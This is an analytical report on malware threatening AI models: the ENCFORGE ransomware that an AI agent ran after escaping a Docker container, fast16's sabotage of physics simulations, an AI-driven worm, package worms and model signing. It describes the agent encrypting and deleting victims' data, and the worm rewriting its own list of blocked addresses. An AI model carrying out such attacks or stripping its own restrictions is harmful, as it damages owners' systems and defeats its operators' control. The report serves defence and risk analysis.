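ENCFORGE, a ransomware program found in July 2026, has AI models on its list of files to encrypt. It can't spread by itself, and nobody has shown that a real owner has lost a model to it. fast16, a program from 2005, spread between computers by itself and altered the results of particular physics simulations, but it targeted engineering programs rather than AI models.

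### How ENCFORGE reached a server

The security company Sysdig uses the name JADEPUFFER for an attacker who has an AI agent do much of the work. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes the first attack, which began on a server running Langflow, an open-source program for building applications around language models. The server's copy had a known flaw (CVE-2025-3248) that let anyone who could connect to the server run Python code without a password. An update that fixed the flaw was already available, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had warned since May 2025 that attackers were using it.

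The agent used the Langflow server to attack a second machine, a company's database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration entries, deleted the originals along with whole databases, and left a ransom note. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so Clark concludes that paying the ransom would not have recovered the data. He doesn't report the loss of any AI model.

The attacker returned to the same Langflow server in July. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the agent tried to download ENCFORGE into the container running Langflow, and the download failed. But the container had access to the controls of Docker, the software that managed it, and anyone with those controls can take over the whole machine. The agent wrote and corrected six scripts in 5 minutes and 24 seconds, until one could start ENCFORGE outside the container. It ran ENCFORGE first in a mode that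 only scans for files, then in the mode that encrypts them.

Clark links the two attacks mainly through the ransom notes, which gave the same email address.

Other security writers doubt that the agent worked alone. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, cites a colleague's view that a human still directed it, without much skill. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* also reports that the agent did not carry out every step of the first attack. Clark could not find out where the agent got the password for the database server, so a person may have supplied it. The speed of the corrections is better evidence of automation. In the first attack, the agent took 31 seconds to follow a failed login with a 15-line script that fixed the problem.

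### The files on ENCFORGE's list

ENCFORGE chooses files by their extensions, the endings of their names. Its list has about 180, of which Clark names 27.

| Kind of file | Extensions Clark names |
|---|---|
| PyTorch and pickle files | `.pt`, `.pt2`, `.pth`, `.ckpt`, `.pkl`, `.pickle` |
| Other model files | `.safetensors`, `.gguf`, `.ggml`, `.onnx`, `.h5`, `.pb`, `.model` |
| Search indexes | `.faiss` |
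| Training data and other arrays | `.parquet`, `.arrow`, `.feather`, `.tfrecord`, `.npy`, `.npz`, `.vec`, `.duckdb` |
| Apple passwords, programming projects and office documents | `.keychain`, `.keychain-db`, `.xcodeproj`, `.pages`, `.numbers` |

A FAISS index stores text or images as lists of numbers so a program can find similar items quickly. Companies often use one to look up documents for a language model, and they can rebuild it if the documents survive.

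The help text built into ENCFORGE is the best evidence that its author deliberately targeted AI files. It explains how to add more file types, using two examples. One is LoRA files, which hold small sets of extra weights that adapt a model to a task, and the other is an obsolete format that llama.cpp used before GGUF. Someone writing a general-purpose program would have little reason to choose such obscure examples. A long list of file extensions would be weaker evidence, because it could include AI formats by accident, perhaps because someone copied it from elsewhere.

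The author may have been a language model. Clark says that AI agents often include this kind of documentation in the programs they write. But a language model would probably not have chosen those examples unless someone had asked it for a program to attack AI systems.

Clark goes further and writes that ENCFORGE is "not a general-purpose file encryptor" adapted for AI. The evidence for this is weaker. The 22 AI and data extensions he names are about an eighth of the list, and some are also common in scientific work unrelated to AI. ENCFORGE also contains Windows code that closes Outlook, Word and database programs, presumably to encrypt the files they have open. It would damage an ordinary office computer too. The evidence fits a general ransomware program whose author made sure to include AI files.

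A file's extension also doesn't indicate its value, so ENCFORGE would encrypt a copy of a public model as readily as the only copy of a private one. It might miss models in the Hugging Face cache, which stores large files under their hashes, with no extension, and points to them through links with ordinary names. ENCFORGE would encrypt those files only if it follows the links.

### Why encrypting part of a file is enough

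ENCFORGE encrypts files with AES-256, a fast method that uses the same key to lock and unlock data. It then encrypts that key with RSA-2048, a slower method that uses separate keys for locking and unlocking. The program contains only the RSA locking key. The attacker keeps the unlocking key elsewhere, so the victim cannot find it by examining the program. An attacker who has the unlocking key could restore the files, unlike the attacker in the first attack, which had no such arrangement.

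ENCFORGE encrypts only some regions of each file to save time. Models are among the largest files on most machines, and encrypting all of a 14 GB file would take much longer than encrypting a few megabytes and would give the victim more time to notice.

A few damaged regions are enough to ruin a model. Encrypted data looks random, so in a region of 2-byte bfloat16 weights, all 256 possible values of the exponent become about equally likely. Half of those values give a number of size 2 or more, and a quarter give a number larger than 10^19. A region of 1,000,000 bytes holds 500,000 weights, so after encryption it would contain roughly

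500,000 ÷ 2 = 250,000 weights of size 2 or more;

500,000 ÷ 4 = 125,000 weights larger than 10^19.

One such weight can ruin a language model, just as flipping a single exponent bit has ruined one. If the encrypted region includes the header of a safetensors file, the file won't load.

ENCFORGE leaves some regions of a file unchanged, so an owner might salvage some tensors. If the model is a lightly adapted public one, the owner could perhaps fill the gaps from the public version. Clark doesn't give the size or number of the regions, so it is hard to say how much would survive.

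ENCFORGE has no network function, so it can't copy itself to another machine or send files to the attacker. Many ransomware groups now steal data before encrypting it and threaten to publish it, but ENCFORGE's user can demand money only for restoring the encrypted files. A person or an agent has to break into each machine and start the program there. Once running, it can encrypt files on any shared storage the machine can write to, so one run could damage several teams' models.

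### Did a real owner lose a model?

No published evidence shows that ENCFORGE destroyed a model that anyone needed. The Hacker News (2026) points out that Sysdig described a single session, did not name the organisation and did not say how many victims there were. The agent's last script counted the encrypted files, but Sysdig did not publish the count. The Hacker News asked Sysdig how large the campaign was but had received no answer by publication.

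The Langflow server was probably a decoy that Sysdig had set up to study attackers. Clark doesn't say so explicitly in either of his reports, but several details suggest it. He writes that the agent understood "planted" text on the server, meaning somebody had put it there for an intruder to read. The agent saved a stolen password file "inside the jail", a term for an isolated environment. The server also still had the same flaw when the attacker returned, after Sysdig had recorded and published the first attack. A company that knew about the break-in would normally have fixed the flaw or disconnected the machine.

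If the server was a decoy, any models on it were probably bait. The database server in the first attack was a different machine and seems to have belonged to a real company, although Sysdig knows about that part of the attack only from the commands it captured.

Clark also suggests that the attacker had more targets, citing the task label that the agent gave ENCFORGE, which included "gcp", the usual abbreviation for Google's cloud service, and "h1". The label may mean that this was the first machine of many, but an attacker with only one target could equally have used it.

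Other accounts describe a much larger event than these few facts support. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the attack caused "significant financial and operational harm". The entry's summary is labelled as AI-written. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* reports that the program "swept every model variant on shared storage in one pass". Clark had described this as a danger, but the magazine reported it as something observed. He had written that companies often keep several versions of a model on shared storage, and that one run would encrypt them all.

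Sysdig is the main source for these attacks, but it also sells security software, and Clark's report says its customers already have rules for detecting them. Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026), last updated in October, still describes the first JADEPUFFER case as the report of a single vendor. Sysdig published the hashes of ENCFORGE, so other researchers who obtain the program can check the list of extensions, the help text and the encryption, but they can't check what happened on the server because only Sysdig has those records.

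### What would it cost to replace a model?

Clark estimates that rebuilding one encrypted model would cost between $75,000 and $500,000. The estimate is for a "representative" model that a company has adapted from an existing one using its own data. He says it covers several training runs at current prices for rented computers and the time of the engineers who manage them, but he gives no breakdown. The news reports that repeat the figure add no evidence.

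The estimate seems closer to the cost of developing a model than to the cost of rebuilding it. Clark explains that the computing for one training run is fairly cheap, and that most of the expense comes from experiments and the people who design them. A company that has lost the weights but still has the settings, training program and data doesn't need to repeat all the experiments. If it made ten training runs to find the right settings, it could repeat just the last one, for about a tenth of the computing. ENCFORGE's list includes common formats for training data, so a company that keeps everything on one machine could lose the data as well, and would have to reconstruct it before training.

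The figure is much too high for someone who can download a public model again, and much too low for a company that has lost every copy of a large model it trained from scratch, since replacing it could cost many millions of dollars.

Clark also writes that encrypted models "cannot be restored", which is true only if the owner has no usable backup. Later in the report, he discusses restoring a model from a backup and advises companies to keep copies that an attacker can't alter. He argues that a backup may be weeks or months old, so the company would lose all the training since then. That can happen during a long training run, but a finished model's weights no longer change, so a copy from six months ago is as good as the original. A finished model is therefore easier to protect with backups than a customer database, which may change every minute.

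### How fast16 spread and chose its programs

SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, published *fast16* in April 2026 and updated it in May. The report describes malware whose main parts date from July and August 2005. The researchers were looking for early malware that contained Lua, a small programming language, when they noticed an apparently ordinary Windows program. Text inside the program included the name of a driver, fast16. Drivers run as part of the operating system and have far more power than ordinary programs.

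The name fast16 had already appeared in 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked files from the US National Security Agency. The files included a list of drivers that the agency's hackers might find on a computer they had entered, with instructions for each one. The entry for fast16 read "nothing to see here".

This suggests that the agency knew about fast16 and did not want its staff to interfere with it. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls it almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and says it was used against Iran. SentinelLABS agrees that a state was responsible but doesn't name one. The leaked list is good evidence that the agency recognised the driver, but an ally could have made the driver, and the list doesn't mention a target.

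fast16 had two main parts. The first was a worm for Windows 2000 and Windows XP. It looked for other computers on the same network, copied itself to those whose shared folders had weak or default administrator passwords, and started itself there. According to Symantec's *Fast16*, a later analysis by the security company's Threat Hunter Team, the worm checked that each new machine had a local network address, so it would stay inside the organisation it had entered. It also looked for 18 security products and normally would not install itself if it found any of them.

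The second part, the driver, did the damage. It sat between the disk and the rest of the system and watched for programs about to run. To save time, it first checked each program for the word "Intel" at a certain place near the start of the file. Intel's compiler, a tool that turns a programmer's code into a program the computer can run, often left that word there. The attackers evidently knew that the makers of their target software used this compiler.

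The driver then compared the program with 101 rules. Most rules described a short sequence of instructions and the change to make when the driver found it. Symantec sorted the rules into nine or ten groups, each for a different version of the target software. This suggests that the attackers had probably kept up with their victims' updates for years.

The driver changed the program's instructions as they were loaded into memory but left the program on the disk unchanged. Someone who removed the disk and compared the program with a clean copy would have found no difference. A malicious driver could similarly falsify a model's answers by changing the program that runs the model, without altering the weights or their hashes.

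### What fast16 falsified

SentinelLABS found one change that didn't look like ordinary malware, a block of arithmetic that multiplied the numbers in three arrays. To find out which programs it was meant for, the researchers searched a large collection of software from the period for the sequences in the rules. Fewer than ten files matched two or more. The strongest matches were with LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, which engineers use to design buildings; and MOHID, which models the movement of water.

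These matches made the three packages likely targets but did not prove that fast16 worked on them, because short sequences of instructions can turn up in unrelated programs, especially ones built with the same compiler. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), published within days of the discovery, identified LS-DYNA as the most likely target but acknowledged having no solid evidence. It did establish how the code altered results. The code waited until a simulation had reached a certain stage. It then left results unchanged below one threshold, reduced them linearly between that threshold and a second, and used a fixed value above the second.

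Symantec later confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and added AUTODYN, another program that simulates explosions. It did not confirm PKPM or MOHID, though it said some of the rules could belong to other programs.

In LS-DYNA, fast16 acted only if the user had chosen one of three mathematical models for high explosives. It then waited until the simulated material reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. From that point it reduced the pressure in the results, following a line that would reach 1 percent of the true value at a density of 60. If d is the density, then

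reported pressure ÷ true pressure = 1 − 0.99 × (d − 30) ÷ 30.

At a density of 33, the result is 1 − 0.099 = 0.901, so the program reports about 90 percent of the true pressure. At a density of 45, it reports about half the true pressure.

Symantec concludes that the simulations were of nuclear weapons, in which explosives compress a uranium core. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and Symantec says it can reach 30 only inside such a device. Reversemode had also found the number 19 among fast16's settings, before anyone knew that the numbers were densities. Tungsten and gold are about as dense as uranium, so a density of 19 doesn't prove that the material was uranium. But few people need to simulate explosives compressing gold, and Symantec consulted the Institute for Science and International Security, which studies nuclear weapons programmes.

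The link to Iran is less direct. SentinelLABS cites public reports that Iranian scientists used LS-DYNA in work relevant to nuclear weapons. But other countries also used LS-DYNA, and nobody has published evidence from an infected Iranian computer.

### Why a second computer would have agreed

An engineer who doubts a result can run the same calculation on another computer. This catches a fault in the first machine, because two computers are unlikely to develop the same fault at once. The fast16 malware defeated this check by infecting neighbouring machines too. For example, if the true pressure is 100 units and both infected computers report 90, the engineer becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

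The check works only if the second computer is unlikely to be infected too. A computer on a separate network would have been suitable. A neighbouring computer with any of the 18 security products might also have worked, since the worm normally avoided those machines. A different simulation program might have worked even on an infected machine, because the driver changed only programs that matched its rules.

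Comparing LS-DYNA with AUTODYN would have been less reliable, because fast16 altered both, though not by the same amount. Symantec lists four settings for AUTODYN, each with its own end point for the line. At a density of 33, these settings give between 73 and 94 percent of the true pressure, compared with 90 percent in LS-DYNA. A careful engineer who ran both programs might have noticed the difference, although two simulation programs seldom agree exactly.

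Testing the software on familiar problems would not have revealed the tampering. A car crash simulation involves neither high explosives nor metal at a density of 30, so fast16 did not alter its results. A backdoored model similarly behaves normally until its input contains the trigger.

It is unknown whether fast16 fooled anyone. SentinelLABS describes "small but systematic errors", and Schneier on Security quotes a description of fast16 as the most subtle form of sabotage seen in malware. Symantec is less sure that it was subtle, because changing one output and leaving related ones alone could produce results that an expert would find inconsistent. One routine was cruder and cut some values to a tenth all at once.

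Symantec also noticed that the attackers had added rules for an older version of the software after those for a newer one. It suggests, while acknowledging that this is a guess, that the users had seen something wrong and gone back to the older version, and that the attackers then targeted that version too. If so, the users knew that their results were bad but blamed the software. The sabotage could still have delayed them by months.

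fast16 itself is no longer much of a threat, because the driver doesn't work on Windows 7 or later. Its history is still a warning about detection. Someone uploaded the worm to VirusTotal nearly ten years before SentinelLABS published its findings, and only one of the site's antivirus programs has ever flagged it, with limited confidence.

### Narrow and indiscriminate damage

How widely malware spreads and how selectively it does damage are separate choices. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, infected tens of thousands of Windows computers worldwide but sabotaged only industrial controllers set up like those at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Most of its victims lost only the time they spent removing it. The Witty worm of 2004 could infect only computers running certain security products from one company, about 12,000 machines, but it overwrote random parts of their disks. NotPetya was indiscriminate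 in both its spread and its damage. In 2017 it entered companies through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, spread through their networks and made whole computers unusable. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not get their files back. The US government put the total damage at about $10 billion, much of it to firms outside Ukraine that had no part in the conflict behind the attack.

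Selective damage takes more preparation. The makers of Stuxnet and fast16 needed detailed knowledge of one site's equipment or software, and fast16's makers had to change its rules whenever the victims changed software versions. Building ENCFORGE took much less knowledge, because a list of file extensions works on any machine where models have the usual extensions. But ENCFORGE has no means of spreading, and none of the worms looked for AI models.

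## Could self-spreading malware selectively damage AI models?

Self-spreading malware could plausibly destroy AI models that exist in only a few connected copies, but no published report describes a case. It would have to spread to the machines that hold a model, recognise the model's files, damage them, and stop the owner from restoring them. Researchers and criminals have demonstrated all four abilities, but in separate programs. Damaging the files is the easiest part, while telling one model from another and reaching every copy are much harder.

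### A worm that works out its own attacks

Most worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so owners can stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks use. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm from the University of Toronto and its partners that instead uses an openly published language model to examine each machine, look for a weakness and write an attack to suit it.

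If the worm takes over a machine with a powerful graphics processor, it can install its language model there. Copies on weaker machines then send their requests to that model. Because the worm runs its own model, an AI company can't stop it by closing an account.

The researchers released the worm in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. They had planted at least one weakness in every machine. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, with nobody directing the worm.

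| What the worm did | Machines, average per run | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained an administrator's control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Started a new copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% |

The paper gives the second share as 73.8 percent of the network, but that figure is a percentage of the machines whose weakness the worm had identified (23.1 divided by 31.3).

Only 44 percent of the worm's attempts to break in succeeded, mostly because of mistakes in the attack code it wrote. It still took over most of the network because its copies kept trying. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of three would succeed is

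1 − 0.56³ ≈ 82%.

The worm did less well than this over a whole week, because some machines defeated it repeatedly.

Three extra machines had flaws that became public in 2026, after the language model's training ended. The worm read the published advisories and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An older language model may therefore still be able to use a new flaw.

The test network was much easier to attack than a well-run company's because every machine was vulnerable, none had antivirus software, and each could connect to all the others. Even so, the worm took about five days to reach half of them. The main runs used a shared pool of graphics processors, so they didn't test whether the worm could set up its own language model. In a separate test, it did so in 22 of 32 attempts.

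*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the experiment as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden, because the researchers deliberately left out concealment. It adds that patching, cancelling stolen credentials and dividing a network into separate parts would still interrupt the spread. The experiment measured how well the worm found, entered and copied itself to machines, but did not test damage to AI models.

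The worm's slow pace may not last. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could break into a vulnerable machine and install a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's Opus 4 succeeded in 6 percent of attempts. The later Opus 4.6, copying the weights of the open model Qwen, succeeded in 81 percent. A Qwen model small enough to run on one graphics processor succeeded in 33 percent.

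### Worms that spread through software packages

Worms already reach the machines where people build AI systems. They spread through package registries, the public sites where programmers download ready-made code. JavaScript programmers use npm, and Python programmers, including most AI developers, use PyPI.

The best-known of these worms, Shai-Hulud, appeared in September 2025. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm searches the machine for credentials. If it finds one that allows publishing, it adds itself to the developer's packages and publishes the infected versions. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reports that the worm compromised over 500 packages and also looked for keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services.

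Later versions could destroy files too. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* mentions data-wiping functions in the waves of November and December 2025. SANDWORM_MODE, a similar worm from February 2026, had code to erase the user's home directory if it lost access to the sites it needed. Its makers had left this function switched off, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026).

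The May 2026 wave came from a criminal group called TeamPCP. Akamai found that this version leaves a background program running that erases the home directory as soon as someone cancels the stolen credential. An owner who cancels the credential before disconnecting the machine could therefore trigger the wipe.

Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages by the end of that wave's first day, as well as infected PyPI packages. Some of the npm packages were linked to the AI company Mistral. The worm's source code became public the next day, and other people soon released variants. SecurityWeek's *Over 100 NPM, PyPI Packages Hit in New Shai-Hulud Supply Chain Attacks* describes two of them, Miasma and Hades. Another, ChainDrop, followed in August. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports that the attackers had compromised GitHub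 accounts linked to popular libraries.

Registry scanning has not ended these attacks. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that in September, four package releases carrying a payload researchers had already documented got past npm's malware scanning. By October, Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, considered such attacks ordinary.

None of these reports describes a worm that looks for AI models. But the worm versions that erase the home directory would normally also erase the models in the Hugging Face cache, most of which the user could download again. Stolen cloud keys are a greater danger, because they may let an attacker change or delete the checkpoints in a company's own storage.

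### Sticky Pickle

A payload can also spread from one model file to the next. The security firm Trail of Bits built one called Sticky Pickle, described in *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024). An ordinary malicious pickle usually loses its payload when someone trains the model further and saves it, because Python writes a new file. The Sticky Pickle payload stays active after loading and adds itself to the new file. It can also alter the model in memory and change its own appearance in each new file to make scanning harder.

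Sticky Pickle spreads only when someone loads the infected file, saves a new version as a pickle, and passes that version to someone else, so it is not a worm in the usual sense. Trail of Bits demonstrated the mechanism but did not measure how far it would spread among real users.

Saving only the weights in safetensors format would remove the payload. PyTorch's weights-only loading should also refuse the infected file. Teams that pass complete pickle checkpoints from project to project are most at risk, because one infected download could affect every model they derive from it.

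### Finding models and choosing between them

Malware can find AI models quite easily by the size of their files or, as ENCFORGE does, by their extensions. Other malware looks for the machines that run models. Callahan, on the site Forkast, describes NadMesh, a network of hijacked computers that searches for exposed copies of Ollama, Langflow and similar programs. NadMesh's operators want the cloud keys on those machines rather than the models.

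Choosing one model from many is much harder. A company that adapts a public model usually keeps its architecture, tensor names and file names, so the private version looks much like the public one. A 14 GB file might be a copy of Mistral-7B or the only result of a year's work. A hash can identify an exact file, but it changes whenever the owner trains the model further.

Intruders have identified valuable models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that extortion groups stole private models and related research in the second quarter of 2026, then threatened to publish them. A human intruder can read a company's documents to work out which models matter. No report describes a worm doing this by itself, although fast16 recognised particular simulation programs because its makers had studied them in advance.

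The closest recent case of selective destruction by a worm targeted computers rather than AI models. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that in March TeamPCP released a worm that spread through poorly secured cloud services and erased data on systems set to Iran's time zone or to Farsi. Applying this rule requires only checking a computer's settings, which don't show which files are valuable.

Guan and colleagues suggest that a state could combine an AI-driven worm with a way of selecting targets, but didn't test this. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* reports that their worm found a list of blocked network addresses in its own code and rewrote it without being told to. A worm that can remove its own restrictions might damage machines that its makers meant to spare.

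### Damage after the worm arrives

Malware that can write to a model file can ruin it almost at once, since flipping the signs of two weights has been enough to disable a large language model. The main obstacle is getting write permission. A worm on a developer's laptop can normally change that developer's files, but a well-run company lets very few accounts change its released models.

The owner is also more likely to notice obvious damage. If models started to fail on the first infected machine, a worm spreading at the Toronto worm's pace would leave the owner days to disconnect the others. Subtle damage would give less warning but takes more preparation. Nobody has published a test in which a worm spread through a network and quietly altered the models it found.

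### How many copies would have to be lost?

The loss of a model is permanent only if no good copy survives, so ransomware makers often attack the victim's means of recovery. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) describes a sample of Qilin ransomware that could delete the earlier file versions that Windows keeps. Another program, from the INC group, can delete snapshots, which are saved states of a disk. Both methods work only on copies the infected machine has permission to delete.

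A worm could hardly eliminate a popular open model, because copies exist on the hub, on corporate mirrors and on many unrelated machines, some of them offline. A private fine-tune (a public model that a company has trained further on its own data) would be easier to eliminate, because it may exist in only two or three places, all under that company's control.

An unfinished training run is the hardest to protect. Suppose a training program saves a checkpoint every two hours, and the company copies one to separate storage once a week. If malware destroys the training cluster's disk, the company could lose seven days of work instead of two hours.

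The Toronto results allow a rough calculation for a private model. The worm reached about 62 percent of the machines. If a company keeps three copies on three such machines, and the worm reaches each one independently, the chance that it reaches all three is

0.62 × 0.62 × 0.62 ≈ 0.24, or 24 percent.

Shared passwords make this worse. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the worm steals one password that opens all three machines. If it doesn't, suppose it reaches each machine with probability 0.457. The risk to any one machine is unchanged, because

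0.3 + 0.7 × 0.457 ≈ 0.62.

But the chance of losing all three copies rises to

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.457³ ≈ 0.37, or 37 percent.

If the password were the only way in, the worm would reach all three machines or none, and the chance would be the full 62 percent. This is a realistic concern because the Toronto worm shared the passwords it found with all its other copies.

An offline copy nearly removes the risk. If the company moves one of the three copies to a disconnected drive, and there is a 1 percent chance that the drive will be unreadable when needed, the chance of losing everything is

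0.62 × 0.62 × 0.01 ≈ 0.004, or 0.4 percent.

The figure of 0.62 is too high for most real networks, since every machine in the experiment was vulnerable. It also rests on the assumption that a worm can change the model on any machine it reaches. If the true figure were 0.1, the chance of losing three independent copies would be 0.1 cubed, or 0.1 percent. A 1 percent chance that an attacker gets a password shared by all three would then be ten times as large. For an owner with reasonably secure machines, what the copies have in common therefore matters more than how many there are.

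### Has any malware done all four?

No published report appears to describe malware that spreads by itself, singles out AI models, damages them and attacks their backups. The table compares the closest cases.

| Malware | Spreads by itself | Singles out AI models | Damages files | Attacks backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto worm | Yes, in a laboratory | No | Not tested | Not tested |
| Shai-Hulud and its variants | Yes | No | Some versions can erase the home directory | Not reported |
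| TeamPCP's worm of March 2026 | Yes | No, it selects computers by time zone or language | Erases data | Not reported |
| Sticky Pickle | Only when people save and share models | Yes, those in pickle files | Can alter the model | No |
| ENCFORGE | No | Yes, by file extension, along with other files | Encrypts them | Not reported |
| fast16 | Yes | No, it selected simulation programs | Falsified results but left files unchanged | No |
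| Qilin and INC ransomware | Not reported | No | Encrypts them | Yes |

No case is known, but one could exist, since about 20 years passed between the creation of fast16 and the first public explanation of it. The table doesn't show, though, that someone could easily combine the parts. A credential that lets a worm publish software packages, for example, may give it no access to the company's backup storage.

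### The case for serious concern

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate how much more damage AI could cause by helping people build worms that encrypt, erase or corrupt data. The report concerns data in general, but a worm that encrypted everything it reached would destroy stored models too.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that the WannaCry worm of 2017 caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They think the worst versions of these attacks could have cost around $100 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch, which stopped it after seven hours.

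One argument is that few people can build a worm that selectively damages AI models, because it needs an "elite exploit", an attack that works on widely used software, requires no action from the user and gives the attacker extensive control. WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and the Shadow Brokers had leaked.

Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and experienced forecasters to imagine that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit within three months. Under that assumption, the median estimated chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and the median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

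These figures are rough because each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents. The scenario also assumed that anyone could download the AI models and use them without safeguards. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which appeared after the survey, is much better at developing exploits. When they wrote, they didn't think the threshold had been met, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public.

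The Toronto worm is concerning for a different reason, because it spread without an elite exploit. It used known flaws, weak passwords and careless settings, and it adapted to each machine. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* called the study a "wake-up call". The study doesn't refute Halstead and Righetti, who are concerned with worms that spread around the world. WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days, while the Toronto worm took five days to spread through half of a small network. But an attacker who wants to destroy one company's model only has to reach that company's copies, and a slow worm might be enough.

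### Reasons for doubt

Most of the attackers in these cases wanted money. Destroying a model earns money only if the owner pays to get it back, and an owner with a good backup has no reason to pay. An attacker who steals a private model can sell it or threaten to publish it, even if the owner has backups. The package worms and NadMesh also steal something criminals can use or sell immediately, in their case credentials.

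This argument is weaker for states and for criminals with political aims. Krebs on Security describes TeamPCP as financially motivated, but the group's March 2026 worm erased data instead of stealing it when it found an Iranian system. Akamai notes that the ransomware group Vect had announced a partnership with TeamPCP, which may mean that TeamPCP is moving towards extortion. Halstead and Righetti's respondents disagreed considerably about how willing states would be to release a destructive worm.

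A second reason for doubt is that familiar defences still work. Guan and colleagues describe their open network as a worst case and recommend dividing networks into small parts, so that a worm on one machine can reach only a few others. They also note that a worm that pauses to reason about each target gives defenders more time than one that repeats a fixed attack, though they expect this advantage to shrink as language models get faster.

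An attacker who just wants to hurt a company would also gain little by singling out its AI models. Malware that encrypts everything ruins the models too, and its maker doesn't have to learn which ones matter. This makes a worm built specifically to target AI models less likely, but the models are no safer from an ordinary destructive worm.

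## How can an owner detect tampering and recover a damaged model?

An owner can detect any change to a model file by comparing its hash with one recorded when the file was good, and can undo the damage by restoring a good copy stored where the attacker couldn't alter or delete it. The owner has to record the hash and make the copy before the attack. Comparing hashes gives less protection to people who download a stranger's model, because the model may already have been harmful when its hash was recorded.

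### Signing a model made of many files

A publisher makes a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. One signature can cover a whole model if the publisher signs a list of its files' hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, standardised this method in June 2025 as OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it works with models of any format and size. Signing and checking take four steps:

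1. The publisher's program calculates the hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes the hashes in a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result in a separate signature file, so the model's own files don't change.
4. Before loading the model, the user's program checks the signature, recalculates every hash and compares the results with the manifest.

Suppose an attacker has changed the chat template of a small model. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

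| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the user's copy |
|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | e8a3… | e8a3… |
| `config.json` | 41c9… | 41c9… |
| `chat_template.jinja` | b07e… | 52d1… |

The template's two hashes differ, so the program should refuse to load the model. The attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but then the signature would no longer match, and making a new signature requires the secret key. The program should also reject any file that isn't in the manifest. Otherwise an attacker could add a Python file without changing any other file.

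Many publishers sign only the weights, which leaves the template and configuration open to attack. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack the paper describes. People rarely do this on open hubs, because they treat templates and configuration files as text that anyone may need to edit.

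### How Sigstore avoids long-lived keys

A publisher who signs with the same secret key for years has to protect it all that time. Sigstore, a free signing system, replaces that key with one that the publisher uses only once. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes its main parts as short-lived keys, a login identity and a public log.

The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account. Sigstore issues a certificate linking a temporary key to that account, and the publisher's program signs the manifest with the key, then discards the key. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Users can then confirm that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid, and publishers can search the log for signatures they didn't make. *Sentry* points out that anyone can verify the files using the log together with the signature file.

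The user still has to know whose signature to expect. The OMS tool requires the publisher's login identity and the login provider. Without this check, a valid signature from anyone would be enough. Mithril Security, for example, could have validly signed PoisonGPT with its own account.

### Who signs models, and who checks?

NVIDIA signs the models in NGC, its catalogue, just before publishing them. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Google's model hub, Kaggle, has also integrated OMS.

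Signature checking has lagged behind signing. Kliukovkin (2026) writes in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that companies still have to set up signature checks by hand for the models their servers download. No figure was found for the share of models that publishers signed in 2026, or for how many downloaders verify signatures.

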